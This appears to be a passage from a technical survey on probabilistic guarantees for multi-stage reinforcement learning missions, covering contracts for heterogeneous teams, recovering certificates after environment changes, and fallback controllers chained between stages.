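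The success rates in these experiments are estimates with the same weakness as the doorway example. For the grid labyrinth, Neary and colleagues ran each policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states, but their theorem needs the success probability from the worst entry state. Even for estimating the average, 300 runs are not many. If all five policies on the detour succeeded in every run, the product of their lower bounds would be only 92.6% at 95% confidence overall.

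Testing the stages separately also takes more runs. To show with 95% confidence that a three-stage mission succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 successful runs of the whole mission, or 240 of each stage. Runs of the whole mission also start each stage where the previous one ended, so they avoid the doorway problem. Separate tests are worthwhile when the designer wants to reuse the stages in other missions.

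*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the contracts to teams whose members have different abilities. It defines the success probability as the lowest from any state in the entry set, and any agent that achieves it within the time limit can take over the stage. In the paper's maze, a king, a knight and a rook press plates that open gates for one another. When the king could not do its part on one route, the optimiser chose another route and later moved several tasks from one piece to another. On three other benchmarks, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation run. But Klukas and Neary point out that their estimates are not certified bounds, because certification would have to hold uniformly over the entry set. A tester can run enough trials from each state in a set of 20, but a continuous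 set needs a certificate or a limit on how quickly the success probability changes with the state.

Some missions have stages that repeat with small changes. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains one network as a certificate for a sequence of reach-avoid tasks, with the task's number as an input. It trains the network on trajectories from the first few tasks and tests it on later ones. Applying the product rule would still require a proof for each later task.

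### Rerouting after a change

A chain of certificates can become invalid when one part of the environment changes, for example when water spills in a warehouse. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) recovers what guarantees it can without new training. It assumes only that the changed region is known, and allows the system to behave in any way inside it.

This approach counts every visit to the region as a failure. If the lowest value of the certificate V in the region is m ≥ 1, V still guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − 1/m or the original bound, whichever is lower. In the corridor, V is 9 at position 4, so if the floor there becomes unreliable, the guarantee from position 2 drops from 96.3% to 88.9%. The true probability is 94.1% if position 4 turns out to be fatal. When m is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee.

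After updating every edge, Lutz and colleagues look for the path with the largest product. They give each edge the length −log p, so the largest product becomes the shortest path, which standard software finds quickly. In one example with the nine rooms, a spill reduces the bound for the original route to zero, but another route still has

0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.34.

With the quick method, the best route's bound averaged 0.38 over seven possible locations of the change. Computing new certificates from scratch gave 0.20 and repairing the old ones gave 0.42, but both took far longer. The quick method did worst when the change was next to the target room, because every route has to use one of the two final edges and the bounds on both fell sharply.

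### Attaching a fallback to a stage

Neary and colleagues' system has no fallback, and the mission ends if a stage runs out of time. CLAPS has no fallback either and keeps running the current policy after a safety violation. A designer can add a fallback to either method, but its target must be compatible with the rest of the chain.

The simplest choice is a fallback that reaches the stage's own exit set, avoids the stage's failure set, and finishes in the time that remains. Let h(x) be its probability of doing so from state x. Under the value-preserving rule with a deadline, the learned policy and the fallback together complete the stage with probability at least h(x) from any entry state x. The stage's factor in the product is therefore the lowest value of h over the entry set. Later stages need no new proof because the system still enters each one through the same set of states as before.

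A fallback that only brakes helps only if a certified policy can start where the vehicle stops. If the next policy's starting set has a radius of 0.1 metres, a fallback guaranteed only to bring the vehicle within 0.25 metres of the set's centre is not accurate enough, because the vehicle may end up outside the set.

A fallback may also lead to a different region, as long as a certified route continues from it. The designer then has to compare bounds for the whole mission. Suppose one fallback reaches the normal exit with probability 0.9, and the remaining stages have a bound of 0.95. Another retreats to a side room with probability 0.99, but the detour from there has a bound of only 0.8. The retreat itself is more likely to succeed, but it lowers the mission bound from 85.5% to 79.2%. A monitor that can choose between the two should multiply each fallback's h by the bound for the stages that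 follow.

The third possibility is to go back and try again. Suppose that a stage succeeds with probability at least 95% from every entry state and ends in an irreversible failure with probability at most 1%. In the other runs, time runs out in a state from which a fallback can return the system to the entry set with probability at least 95%. A single retry then raises the stage's bound to

0.95 + 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 98.6%,

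which is enough for a three-stage mission at 95%. The supervisor has to limit the number of retries and include them in the time limit, and the designer has to prove that the timed-out states are in the fallback's recoverable region.

CALF-Wrapper can run a stage that has no failure set, and its finite-time bound then serves as the stage's contract. The designer must check that the limits on distance and critic interruptions hold from every entry state. The wrapper also needs a new v_best at the start of each stage, because critics trained for different goals have values on different scales.

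The fallback need not hold the system in the exit set if the next policy starts as soon as the system enters it, but it must if the mission has to wait. In Klukas and Neary's maze, some gates open only while two pieces are both on their plates. The piece that arrives first has to stay on its plate while the other moves, and a fallback that let it drift off would close the gate again.
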